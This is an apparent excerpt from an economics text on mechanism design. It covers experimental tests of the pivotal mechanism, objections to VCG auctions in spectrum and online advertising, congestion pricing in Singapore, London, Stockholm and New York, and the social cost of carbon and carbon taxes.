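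In the pivotal version, a project was worth −6 to player 1 and 8 to player 2, so the pair should have carried it out. If player 2 was honest, player 1 did equally well with any report of −8 or more, since the project went ahead in every case. In the other version, the players' ideal levels of a public good were 12 and 17, and they received the average of the levels they reported. With the payments, misreporting by z cost a player z²/2 (8 for a misreport of 4), whatever the other player did.

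Both players chose a dominant strategy in 81% of pairs when every lie was costly, but in only 50% under the pivotal mechanism. The 180 pivotal pairs ended up as follows:

| Choices | Pairs | Project went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both players chose a dominant strategy | 90 | Yes |
| Another Nash equilibrium, right decision | 60 | Yes |
| Another Nash equilibrium, wrong decision | 1 | No |
| No equilibrium | 29 | No |

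Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2003), in *Secure Implementation*, blame such failures partly on the other equilibria that most dominant-strategy mechanisms have. They call a mechanism secure if all its Nash equilibria give the right outcome. The averaging mechanism is secure, but the pivotal mechanism and the second-price auction are not. Only one of the 30 wrong decisions in the table was an equilibrium, which gives this explanation little support. Weak incentives fit the results better, since in 60 pairs at least one player departed from the dominant strategy without losing anything.

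The pivotal design also gave the players a reason to dislike the honest outcome. If both were honest, player 1 lost 6 from the project, and player 2 gained 8 but had to pay 6. Because the payment went to neither player, together they ended up 4 worse off than if they had rejected the project and paid nothing.

The pivotal mechanism has also done poorly in more recent tests. *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism* (2022) reports that voluntary contributions produced a larger total surplus and left fewer people worse off. But the subjects knew each other's payoffs, so the experiment removed the private information that VCG payments are meant to deal with.

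Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024) studied a different dominant-strategy mechanism, which divides a fixed amount among people who each have an ideal share. Non-binding feedback on participants' choices greatly improved the results, while a version designed to make the best strategy more obvious did not. The on-screen calculator may likewise explain why the students who tested Montero's auction were mostly honest. People seem to do well when lying would lower their payoff and they can see by how much.

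### Two licences for nothing

A VCG auction can work badly for the seller even if every bidder is honest. *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* (Ausubel and Milgrom, 2006) gives an example with two radio spectrum licences and three bidders. Bidder 1 wants both licences or nothing, and values the pair at $2 billion. Bidders 2 and 3 each want one licence and value it at $2 billion.

The best outcome is to give one licence each to bidders 2 and 3, for a total value of 4 (in billions of dollars). Without bidder 2, the others could get at most 2, either by giving one licence to bidder 3 or by giving both to bidder 1. With bidder 2 present, bidder 3 still gets 2. Bidder 2 therefore costs the others nothing and pays

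2 − 2 = 0.

Bidder 3 pays nothing for the same reason, so the seller gives away two licences that three bidders wanted.

If bidder 3 drops out, bidders 1 and 2 tie at 2 and whichever wins pays 2, so losing a bidder raises the seller's revenue from zero to 2. More generally, if bidder 3 bids an amount b between 0 and 2, bidder 2 pays 2 − b and bidder 3 pays nothing, so the seller's revenue falls by a dollar for each dollar bidder 3 adds to its bid.

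Bidders can exploit this. Suppose bidders 2 and 3 value a licence at only 0.5 each. If everyone bids honestly, bidder 1 wins both licences and pays 1. But if bidders 2 and 3 both bid 2, they win and pay nothing, and the total value falls from 2 to 1. A single bidder could do the same by entering under two names, and neither trick requires bidder 1's help.

The payments can also discourage useful mergers. In the original example, bidders 2 and 3 earn a total of 4 because they get the licences free. If they merged before the auction, they would pay 2 to outbid bidder 1, so they would merge only if merging made the licences worth at least 2 more to them.

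These problems arise because bidder 1 has no use for a single licence. If it valued each licence at 1, whether or not it had the other, bidders 2 and 3 would each pay 1. Items are substitutes for a bidder if a higher price for one never makes the bidder want less of another. Ausubel and Milgrom prove that when the items are substitutes for every bidder, low revenue of this kind, collusion by losing bidders and the use of false names cannot be problems. If even one bidder's values break this condition, some values for the other bidders produce all three problems. This is awkward because the main reason to allow package bids is that some items are worth more together.

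### Budgets, secrets and computation

Rothkopf (2007), in *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical*, adds several objections that apply to simpler auctions too. One is that bidders who expect to lose may not bother to bid. Suppose one bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and the other's anything from 5 to 10. The first bidder gains nothing by bidding when its value is below 5. If it doesn't bid in those cases, the second bidder still wins, but the seller's overall average revenue falls from 4.58 to 3.33.

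Second-price auctions also make it easier for bidders to collude. Suppose two people value an item at $100 and $90, and the first bribes the second to bid no more than $10. The first can still bid $100, so the second would still lose after breaking the deal and bidding $90. In an auction where winners pay their own bids, the first would have to bid about $10 to profit from the deal, and the second could then break it and win by bidding $11.

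A bidder with a limited budget may have no dominant strategy. In an example from Ausubel and Milgrom, bidder A values one licence at 1 and two at 2, but cannot bid more than 1.2. B will pay 0.8 for one licence, and C will pay either 1.1 or nothing for one. If C bids nothing, A does best by winning both licences, which requires bidding less than 0.4 for one. If C bids 1.1, A does best by winning one, which requires bidding more than 0.8 for it. No single bid is best in both cases, even though A would pay only 0.8 in each. Rothkopf once advised a bidder who valued a spectrum licence at $85 million but could finance only $65 million.

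Honest bids also reveal information that bidders may want to hide. Suppose a builder wins a public contract with an honest bid of $100 million, and the next-lowest bid is $150 million. The builder receives $150 million, but its banks, unions and suppliers now know that it can afford to give up $50 million. A bidder that expects this has a reason to exaggerate its costs.

Second-price auctions can also embarrass sellers. When New Zealand used them to sell spectrum, one firm bid NZ$7 million and paid NZ$5,000, and another bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6. The rule worked as designed, but a government will struggle to explain such prices to voters.

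Package auctions can also require too much computation. With 20 items there are more than a million packages, and each bidder may need to value all of them. The seller has to find the best allocation many times, and no known method can do this quickly for every large auction.

*Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* proves that essentially all reasonable approximations for choosing the winners of a package auction destroy the incentive to be honest. Suppose a seller with two items accepts the largest bid first, then the next-largest that still fits. One bidder offers 10 for the pair, and two others each value one item at 8. If all are honest, the seller accepts the bid of 10 and misses the total of 16 from the two smaller bids. But if one of the small bidders offers 11, the seller accepts that bid and then the other small one. By the Clarke formula, the bidder who lied pays 10 − 8 = 2 for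 an item worth 8. By the central identity, this bidder still gains from raising the total, but it can do so only by lying to correct the seller's mistake.

Rothkopf acknowledged that these objections matter more in some settings than in others. A large gap between bids and payments might matter greatly in a government sale but very little when a firm buys from many competing suppliers. Encryption could let people check the result without seeing the bids. Ausubel and Milgrom pointed out that many people tell online auction sites their maximum bids, so concerns about secrecy aren't always decisive.

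Ausubel designed an ascending auction for identical items that gives the same result as Vickrey's, provided no bidder values an extra unit more than the one before. As the price rises, a bidder wins a unit each time its rivals' combined demand falls enough to leave it another one, and it pays the price at that moment. Bidders don't have to reveal how much more they would have paid. They can also cut their demand as they approach their budgets.

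### What spectrum auctions use instead

Since 1994, the US Federal Communications Commission has mostly sold spectrum through auctions in which the prices of many licences rise at the same time over several rounds. Winners pay the final price, so they have some reason to reduce their demand to keep that price low.

Another approach allows package bids but charges more than VCG when VCG revenue is too low. In the example with three bidders, bidder 1 could offer the seller a price of 1 for both licences, and bidder 1 and the seller would be better off than under the VCG result. An outcome is in the core if no such deal is possible. In *Ascending Auctions with Package Bidding*, Ausubel and Milgrom (2001) proposed an auction whose result is in the core if people bid straightforwardly. Several regulators, including Britain's in its 2013 sale of 4G licences, have used package auctions that set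 the core payments closest to the VCG payments.

Under that rule, bidders 2 and 3 each pay 1, so the seller gets 2. But truthful bidding is no longer a dominant strategy. If bidder 2 bids 1 instead of 2, it still wins and pays only 0.5, while bidder 3 pays 1.5. Each therefore has a reason to bid low and let the other cover the cost of beating bidder 1. If both bid less than 1, they lose licences that they value more than bidder 1 does.

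### Selling advertisements

In 2007, Rothkopf knew of no business that had used a general VCG process. Varian and Harris, who both worked at Google, describe in *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice* (2014) how the company considered VCG payments for online advertising in 2002, rejected them, and adopted a version ten years later.

In 2002, Google began selling the advertising slots beside its search results in a generalised second-price auction. The highest bidder gets the top slot and pays the second-highest bid for each click, the second-highest bidder gets the next slot and pays the third-highest bid, and so on. Unlike in a second-price auction for a single item, bidding one's true value is not a dominant strategy.

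Suppose the top slot gets 100 clicks and the second gets 60, and three advertisers value a click at 10, 8 and 5. If all three bid their true values, the first advertiser pays 800 for clicks worth 1,000, gaining 200. If it bid 7, it would get the second slot and pay 300 for clicks worth 600, gaining 300. The VCG payment for the top slot is the harm to the other two advertisers. The second loses 40 clicks worth 8 each and the third loses 60 clicks worth 5 each, so the payment is 620.

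| Rule | Second advertiser's bid | First pays | Second pays | Google collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised second price, all honest | 8 | 800 | 300 | 1,100 |
| Generalised second price, equilibrium with lowest revenue | 6.2 | 620 | 300 | 920 |
| VCG, all honest | 8 | 620 | 300 | 920 |
| VCG, second advertiser keeps its old bid | 6.2 | 548 | 300 | 848 |

The two rules can therefore raise the same revenue, but advertisers have to bid more under VCG. If Google switched to VCG and advertisers kept their old bids, its revenue would fall. This risk was one reason Google rejected VCG in 2002. VCG payments were also harder to explain, and the existing auction was growing so fast that it kept the engineers busy.

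Google reconsidered VCG in 2012 for contextual ads, which appear on web pages about related subjects. By then it sometimes enlarged one good ad and left out the others, and VCG made it much easier to decide when to do this and what to charge. Advertisers could now bid what a click was worth to them without guessing where on the page their ads would appear. Honest bids also allowed contextual ads to compete fairly in exchanges that sold other advertising by second-price auction.

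Google can calculate the payments without predicting how many clicks each slot will get. In the example, it can charge the first advertiser 8 for each click on the top slot and credit it 3 for each click on the second slot. The credit is the difference between what the second and third advertisers would pay for that click. After 100 clicks on the top slot and 60 on the second, the first advertiser owes 800 − 180 = 620.

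Varian and Harris thought that most of the usual objections to VCG did not apply to these auctions. The example supports them on the main objection, since each advertiser wants only one slot, so the slots are substitutes. They conceded that the websites showing the ads did not have the same incentive to be honest as the advertisers. The system Google introduced in late 2012 was not a pure VCG auction, and special cases made it hard to build. They reported that it seemed to be working well, but gave no figures. They also wrote that Facebook sold its advertising by VCG auction.

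Google has since replaced second-price rules with first-price auctions in much of this business. It switched its advertising exchange in 2019 and announced the same change in 2021 for AdSense, which places ads on other companies' websites. After the exchanges changed, honest bids no longer helped contextual ads compete there on equal terms.

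## Road and carbon charges in practice, 1975 to 2026

In theory, the right road toll is the value of the delay that one more car causes everyone else. Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026), in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, note that real schemes differ greatly from this. These schemes charge for only some roads and hours, often at a flat rate, and cities have usually set the rate without estimating the harm each car causes.

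### Singapore, London and Stockholm

Singapore began charging drivers to enter the city centre in 1975, with a paper licence that cost S$3 a day and applied during the morning rush. Traffic entering in those hours fell by 44%. In September 1998, the city switched to electronic gantries, with charges that vary by place and time. Entries to the centre fell by about another 15%, according to *Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes* (2026).

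The Singapore government adjusts these charges to keep traffic within a target range of speeds, such as 20 to 30 kilometres per hour on main roads. It raises the charge when traffic is slower than the target range and lowers it when traffic is faster. This is Baumol and Oates's method for pollution applied to roads, so the target speed may not be the efficient one.

London chose a simpler charge. A 1995 study had proposed £4 for each trip into the centre, but a later working group preferred a licence to drive into, around and out of the zone. The charge began in February 2003 at £5 a day. It gives drivers a reason to stay out of the zone, but no reason to make fewer trips once they have paid for the day.

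In the first year of London's charge, about 18% fewer cars, vans and lorries entered the zone, and delays fell by about 30%. By 2007, delays were back to their old level because roadworks, bus lanes and pedestrian crossings had taken up road space, although traffic was still lighter. *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the New York study, cites evidence that London's charge also reduced traffic on uncharged roads leading to the centre. In Milan, by contrast, traffic increased on roads that offered a way around the zone.

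Stockholm provides unusually clear evidence of how a charge affects traffic, because the city introduced its charge, removed it and then brought it back. From January to July 2006, drivers paid 10 to 20 kronor, depending on the time of day, each time they crossed a ring around the inner city. Traffic across the ring fell by about a fifth, and most of the lost traffic returned when the trial ended. The city's voters narrowly approved the charge in a referendum that September, and it resumed in 2007.

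### How New York arrived at $9

William Vickrey, who devised the second-price auction, first proposed charging drivers to use Manhattan's roads in the 1950s. Congress blocked one plan in 1977, the city withdrew another in 1987, and a third failed in the state Assembly in 2008. The state authorised a charge in 2019, and it began on 5 January 2025. The charge is $9 a day for cars entering Manhattan south of 60th Street at peak times and a quarter of that overnight. Trucks are charged $14.40 or $21.60. Passengers pay 75 cents for each taxi trip and $1.50 for each Uber or Lyft trip.

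The state based the toll on a revenue target. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the city's public transport and collects the toll, had to raise $1 billion a year, according to Streetsblog NYC (2023). Every exemption would therefore raise the toll for everyone else. The MTA's board approved $15, but Governor Kathy Hochul suspended the plan in June 2024 and revived it that November at $9. The toll will rise to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031.

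A traffic model by the policy analyst Charles Komanoff, reported by Streetsblog NYC (2022), suggests that the harm is much greater than any of these figures. At a toll of $10, one more round trip into the zone by car costs other drivers about $140 in delay. At $20 there is less traffic, and the cost falls to about $100. The toll equals the harm at a little over $50, which is therefore the Pigouvian rate in this model. A toll fixed at $140, the harm measured at the $10 toll, would be almost three times that rate.

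A $9 toll can still do a lot of good. The last driver deterred by a $10 toll gives up a trip that was worth at most $10 more than it cost before the toll, and saves other people $140 of delay.

Estimates of congestion costs are rough. Economists estimated that driving in Washington, DC, at peak hours in 2002 had a congestion cost of 28 cents a mile. The Cato Institute calls the precision of that figure misleading, because nobody knew exactly how drivers respond to prices or how traffic affects speed. It quotes advice to set tolls from existing models and then revise them as drivers respond.

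New York's charge is also poorly matched to the congestion each car causes. A driver who enters the zone and parks pays $9, while a ride-hail car can drive around inside it all day for $1.50 a trip. Ostrovsky and Yang (2025) argue that the scheme is relatively ineffective inside the zone because it falls mainly on private cars, which are a minority of the traffic there.

In slides for the Transportation Research Board's *New York City Congestion Pricing* (2026), Komanoff estimates that taxis and ride-hail cars account for nearly half the miles driven in the zone. He proposes charging their passengers 15 cents a minute in taxis and 30 cents a minute in ride-hail cars, instead of charging by the trip. These rates would raise as much money as the present charges, including a surcharge from 2019. In his model, the change would increase the whole scheme's effect on speed from 4.3% to 6.4%, while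 raising the car toll to $12 would increase it only to 5.8%.

Even a well-designed charge at the edge of a zone fails to account for most of the harm from driving, because it doesn't vary with how far or where people drive. In a model of San Francisco, *For Whom the Bridge Tolls* finds that the best such charge achieves only 33% of the gain from charging each trip for the harm it causes.

### Traffic and speed in New York

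The MTA's *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026) estimates that 11% fewer vehicles entered the area between January and October 2025 than would have entered without the toll. The baseline for this estimate comes from counts in October 2022 and October 2023, adjusted for the time of year. In the first nine months, vehicles drove 7.1% fewer miles in the zone than in the same months of 2024. Some drivers changed only the time of their trip. Entries rose between 4 and 5 a.m., just before the peak rate begins, and fell most between 5 and 7 a.m.

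Traffic fell further in the second year. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) reports that weekday entries between March and mid-September 2026 were 3.4% lower than a year earlier. Entries by cars, pickups and vans fell by 7%, while entries by taxis and ride-hail cars rose by 2%.

It is harder to say how much faster the traffic moves, because the measures disagree:

| Source | What it compares | Result |
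|---|---|---|
| Cook and colleagues, Google Maps data | Speeds with the toll and estimated speeds without it | 11% faster |
| MTA, GPS data at peak toll hours | January to October 2025 and the same months of 2024 | 4.6% faster |
| Citizens Budget Commission, taxi and ride-hail records | 2025 and 2024 | About 1% faster |
| City's yellow-taxi indicator, cited by SparkyData | Earlier readings in the city's open records | Lowest on record, at 6.5 mph |

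Only the estimate in the first row is meant to separate the toll's effect from everything else that changed. Cook and colleagues used traffic in other large US cities to estimate how fast New York's would have been without the toll. Their result is consistent with the MTA's if speeds would have fallen by about 6% without the toll. Some of the difference may also arise because the MTA's figure includes two highways that are free to use.

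London's experience shows that streets can slow down for other reasons even when a charge works. Taxis in central Manhattan also became slower during the 2010s, although the number of vehicles entering the area has fallen by about a quarter since the late 1990s, according to SparkyData.

The gain in speed shrank from 15% in the first four months to 10% afterwards. Cook and colleagues think some drivers returned once they learned the roads were faster. Returning drivers can use up the whole gain from a new road, but a toll continues to discourage them.

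The toll has had little effect on air quality. Cook and colleagues found no detectable change in fine particles or in spending at shops and restaurants. The city's health department reached a similar conclusion about air quality in August 2026 (Warren 2026, *Congestion pricing hasn’t changed much about NYC’s air quality, city report finds*). The department also found no increase in pollution near major highways outside the zone, where opponents had expected diverted trucks to raise it.

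Reports conflict on whether New York City's congestion pricing has shortened emergency response times. King (2026), in *NYC Congestion Pricing Cut EMS Response Times By Over A Minute*, describes much faster ambulance responses. But ABC7 New York's *Has Congestion Pricing reduced 911 response times?* (2026) quotes the fire department as saying that response times are "basically flat", with firefighters arriving one second sooner on average.

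### Drivers who pay and drivers who do not

Most trips in the New York area never enter the zone, but many use the same roads as trips that do. Cook and colleagues calculated the share of drivers on each stretch of road who had also driven in the zone before the toll began. Where the share was 80% to 100%, as in the Lincoln and Holland Tunnels, speeds rose by 6.4%. On highways and main roads where it was below 20%, they rose by 1% to 1.5%.

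Trips into the zone became 3.7% faster, trips within it 4% faster, and trips leaving it 6.2% faster. Trips entirely outside the zone became 0.4% to 1.9% faster. The gains were similar in richer and poorer neighbourhoods.

For most people who pay, the time saved is worth less than the toll. The average trip to the zone used to take 36 minutes. If the trip home took as long, a driver now saves about 3.4 minutes a day for $9. In a 2025 version of the study, Cook and colleagues calculated that people driving into the zone benefit overall only if they value their time at more than $153 an hour.

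With all drivers counted, the break-even value of time was at most $21 an hour. If drivers value an hour at $40, together they gain at least $14.3 million a week after paying the tolls. That gain is in addition to the toll revenue, which the Citizens Budget Commission, a New York research group, put at $578 million in 2025, or about $11 million a week.

The theory predicts this when the centre keeps the money. In New York the revenue pays for public transport, which benefits drivers who switch to the subway but not those who keep driving.

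### Putting a price on a tonne of carbon

A road toll concerns delays that happen within minutes. A tonne of carbon dioxide does its harm all over the world and for centuries. Economists call the total the social cost of carbon, and they estimate it with computer models in four steps:

1. Project population, income and emissions far into the future.
2. Add one extra tonne of carbon dioxide this year and calculate how much warmer each later year becomes.
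3. Use a damage function to turn the extra warming into money, counting effects such as lost crops, deaths from heat and flooded land.
4. Convert each year's extra damage into today's money and add up the results.

If the extra tonne does Dₜ of damage t years from now and the discount rate is r, the social cost of carbon is

the sum over all years of Dₜ/(1 + r)ᵗ.

Suppose the tonne does $2 of damage next year, and the damage then grows by 1% a year forever. The sum is then 2/(r − 0.01). The table shows how much the answer depends on the discount rate, the damage function and whose losses count:

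| Discount rate | All losses worldwide | Damage function half as steep | Only losses in a country that bears a tenth of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $200 | $100 | $20 |
| 3% | $100 | $50 | $10 |
| 5% | $50 | $25 | $5 |
| 7% | $33 | $17 | $3 |

The highest figure is 60 times the lowest, although every figure assumes the same amount of warming.

Part of the disagreement over the discount rate is ethical. A common formula is

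r = δ + ηg,

where g is the growth rate of income per person. The term δ reduces the weight of future people simply because they live later. The term η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Suppose incomes grow by 1.5% a year. Someone who gives future people equal weight and sets η at 1 gets a discount rate of 1.5%, which makes the social cost $400 in the example. Someone who sets δ at 1.5% and η at 2 gets a rate of 4.5% and a social cost of $57.

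The damage function is uncertain because nobody has lived in a much warmer world. Most estimates start from how local temperatures affect farms, health and output. In 2024, Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig instead studied how economies fared after changes in global temperature, and estimated a social cost of over $1,000 per tonne.

Governments also disagree about whose losses to count. In 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at $190, counting worldwide damage and using a discount rate of 2%. Donald Trump's first administration had used figures of roughly $1 to $7, because it counted only damage within the United States and used discount rates of 3% and 7%.

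Carbon is easier to price than congestion in one respect. In Komanoff's model, the harm from a car trip falls from $140 to about $50 as the toll reduces traffic. But Weitzman pointed out that a few years of emissions barely change the harm done by each further tonne. A government that knew today's social cost of carbon could therefore set the tax at that level without estimating how far emissions would fall.

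### What a carbon tax does to emissions

Sweden began taxing carbon in 1991. In a 2019 study, the economist Julius Andersson estimated the effect on transport emissions by comparing Sweden with a weighted average of other rich countries, chosen to match Sweden's emissions closely before the tax. From 1990 to 2005, Sweden's transport emissions averaged almost 11% below the comparison. Andersson attributed most of the reduction to the carbon tax and the rest to a sales tax that Sweden had extended to fuel at about the same time.

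Drivers also responded about three times as strongly to the carbon tax as to an equal change in the market price of petrol. A government that uses ordinary price changes to predict the effect of a carbon tax may therefore underestimate it.

### Should the tax be lower because it hurts the poor?

Poorer households spend a larger share of their income on fuel and electricity, so a carbon tax takes a larger share of their income. Craig, Lloyd and Moore (2025), in *Do Distributional Concerns Justify Lower Environmental Taxes?*, ask whether a government that cares about inequality should set the tax below the harm emissions cause. They assume the government can also adjust income tax, although income tax discourages work.

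The answer depends on why richer and poorer people buy different amounts of fuel. Suppose a higher carbon tax costs households earning $50,000 an extra $400 a year and households earning $100,000 an extra $600. The government can cut each group's income tax by the same amount, so that a typical household at each income loses nothing.

Someone who works more and moves from $50,000 to $100,000 gets an income tax cut that is $200 larger. If the higher income also leads them to buy as much fuel as others on $100,000, their carbon tax rises by $200 too. The reward for working more is the same as before, so the government has no reason to set the carbon tax above or below the harm from emissions.

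But people on $100,000 might instead buy more fuel because they have different tastes. The person who moves up might then pay only $100 more in carbon tax while still receiving the $200. This makes extra work more attractive, so a carbon tax above the harm would redistribute income without discouraging work much. If poorer people have the stronger taste for fuel, the best tax is below the harm.

Craig and colleagues used two sets of US data to separate tastes from the effect of income. Spending records from 46,918 households showed how much people at different incomes spend on gasoline, electricity, natural gas and heating fuel. The researchers then asked 1,448 people how their own spending on these would change if they had more money. The two patterns nearly matched, which suggests tastes differ little between income groups.

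At a social cost of $200 per ton, a tax equal to the harm would be about 40 cents for each dollar spent on these fuels. The best flat tax would be only 0.2 cents lower. If the rate could vary between households, it should be about 1.5 cents lower for those earning around $100,000 and rise to 43 cents for those earning close to $250,000.

These figures rely on what people said they would do with extra money. The model also leaves out the tax's effects on wages and the prices of other goods. Two households with the same income can have very different fuel bills, so no change in income tax can compensate both exactly. When Craig and colleagues allowed for these differences, the best tax was even closer to the size of the harm.

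### Refunds, support and repeal

A government can protect most poorer households with an equal refund, without a new income tax schedule. In the example above, if every household received $500, the typical household on $50,000 would gain $100 and the typical household on $100,000 would lose $100. But a household on $50,000 that pays $900 because it heats an old house with oil would still lose $400.

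From 2019, Canada's federal government charged for the carbon in fuel in provinces without an adequate scheme of their own, and returned about 90% of the money to households. Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer estimated that most households got back more than the charge cost them. The rate had reached C$80 per tonne, less than a third of the US agency's $190, when Prime Minister Mark Carney's government cut it to zero on 1 April 2025. Large industrial emitters still had to pay. Australia had repealed its carbon price in 2014, after two years.

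The refunds may have failed to win support because people didn't notice them. In 2022, Matto Mildenberger and colleagues found that many Canadians underestimated how much they received. A driver sees the price of petrol every week, but a refund paid into a bank account four times a year is easy to miss.

Support for road charges has tended to grow after they begin. In Stockholm, 36% of residents were in favour before the launch and 66% a year later, according to the 2025 paper by Cook and colleagues. In New York, 29% were in favour in December 2024, and later research found that voters' opinions improved after the toll started. People can see the clearer streets, unlike the warming that a carbon tax prevents.

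The Trump administration tried to end New York's toll by withdrawing federal approval, and the MTA sued. According to Yemi's *Trump DOJ scrambles for new excuse after judge’s 'breathtaking' rebuke*, Judge Lewis Liman ruled for the MTA in March 2026. The federal government appealed in June, and by November it was arguing that its highway agency could reverse its approval at any time.
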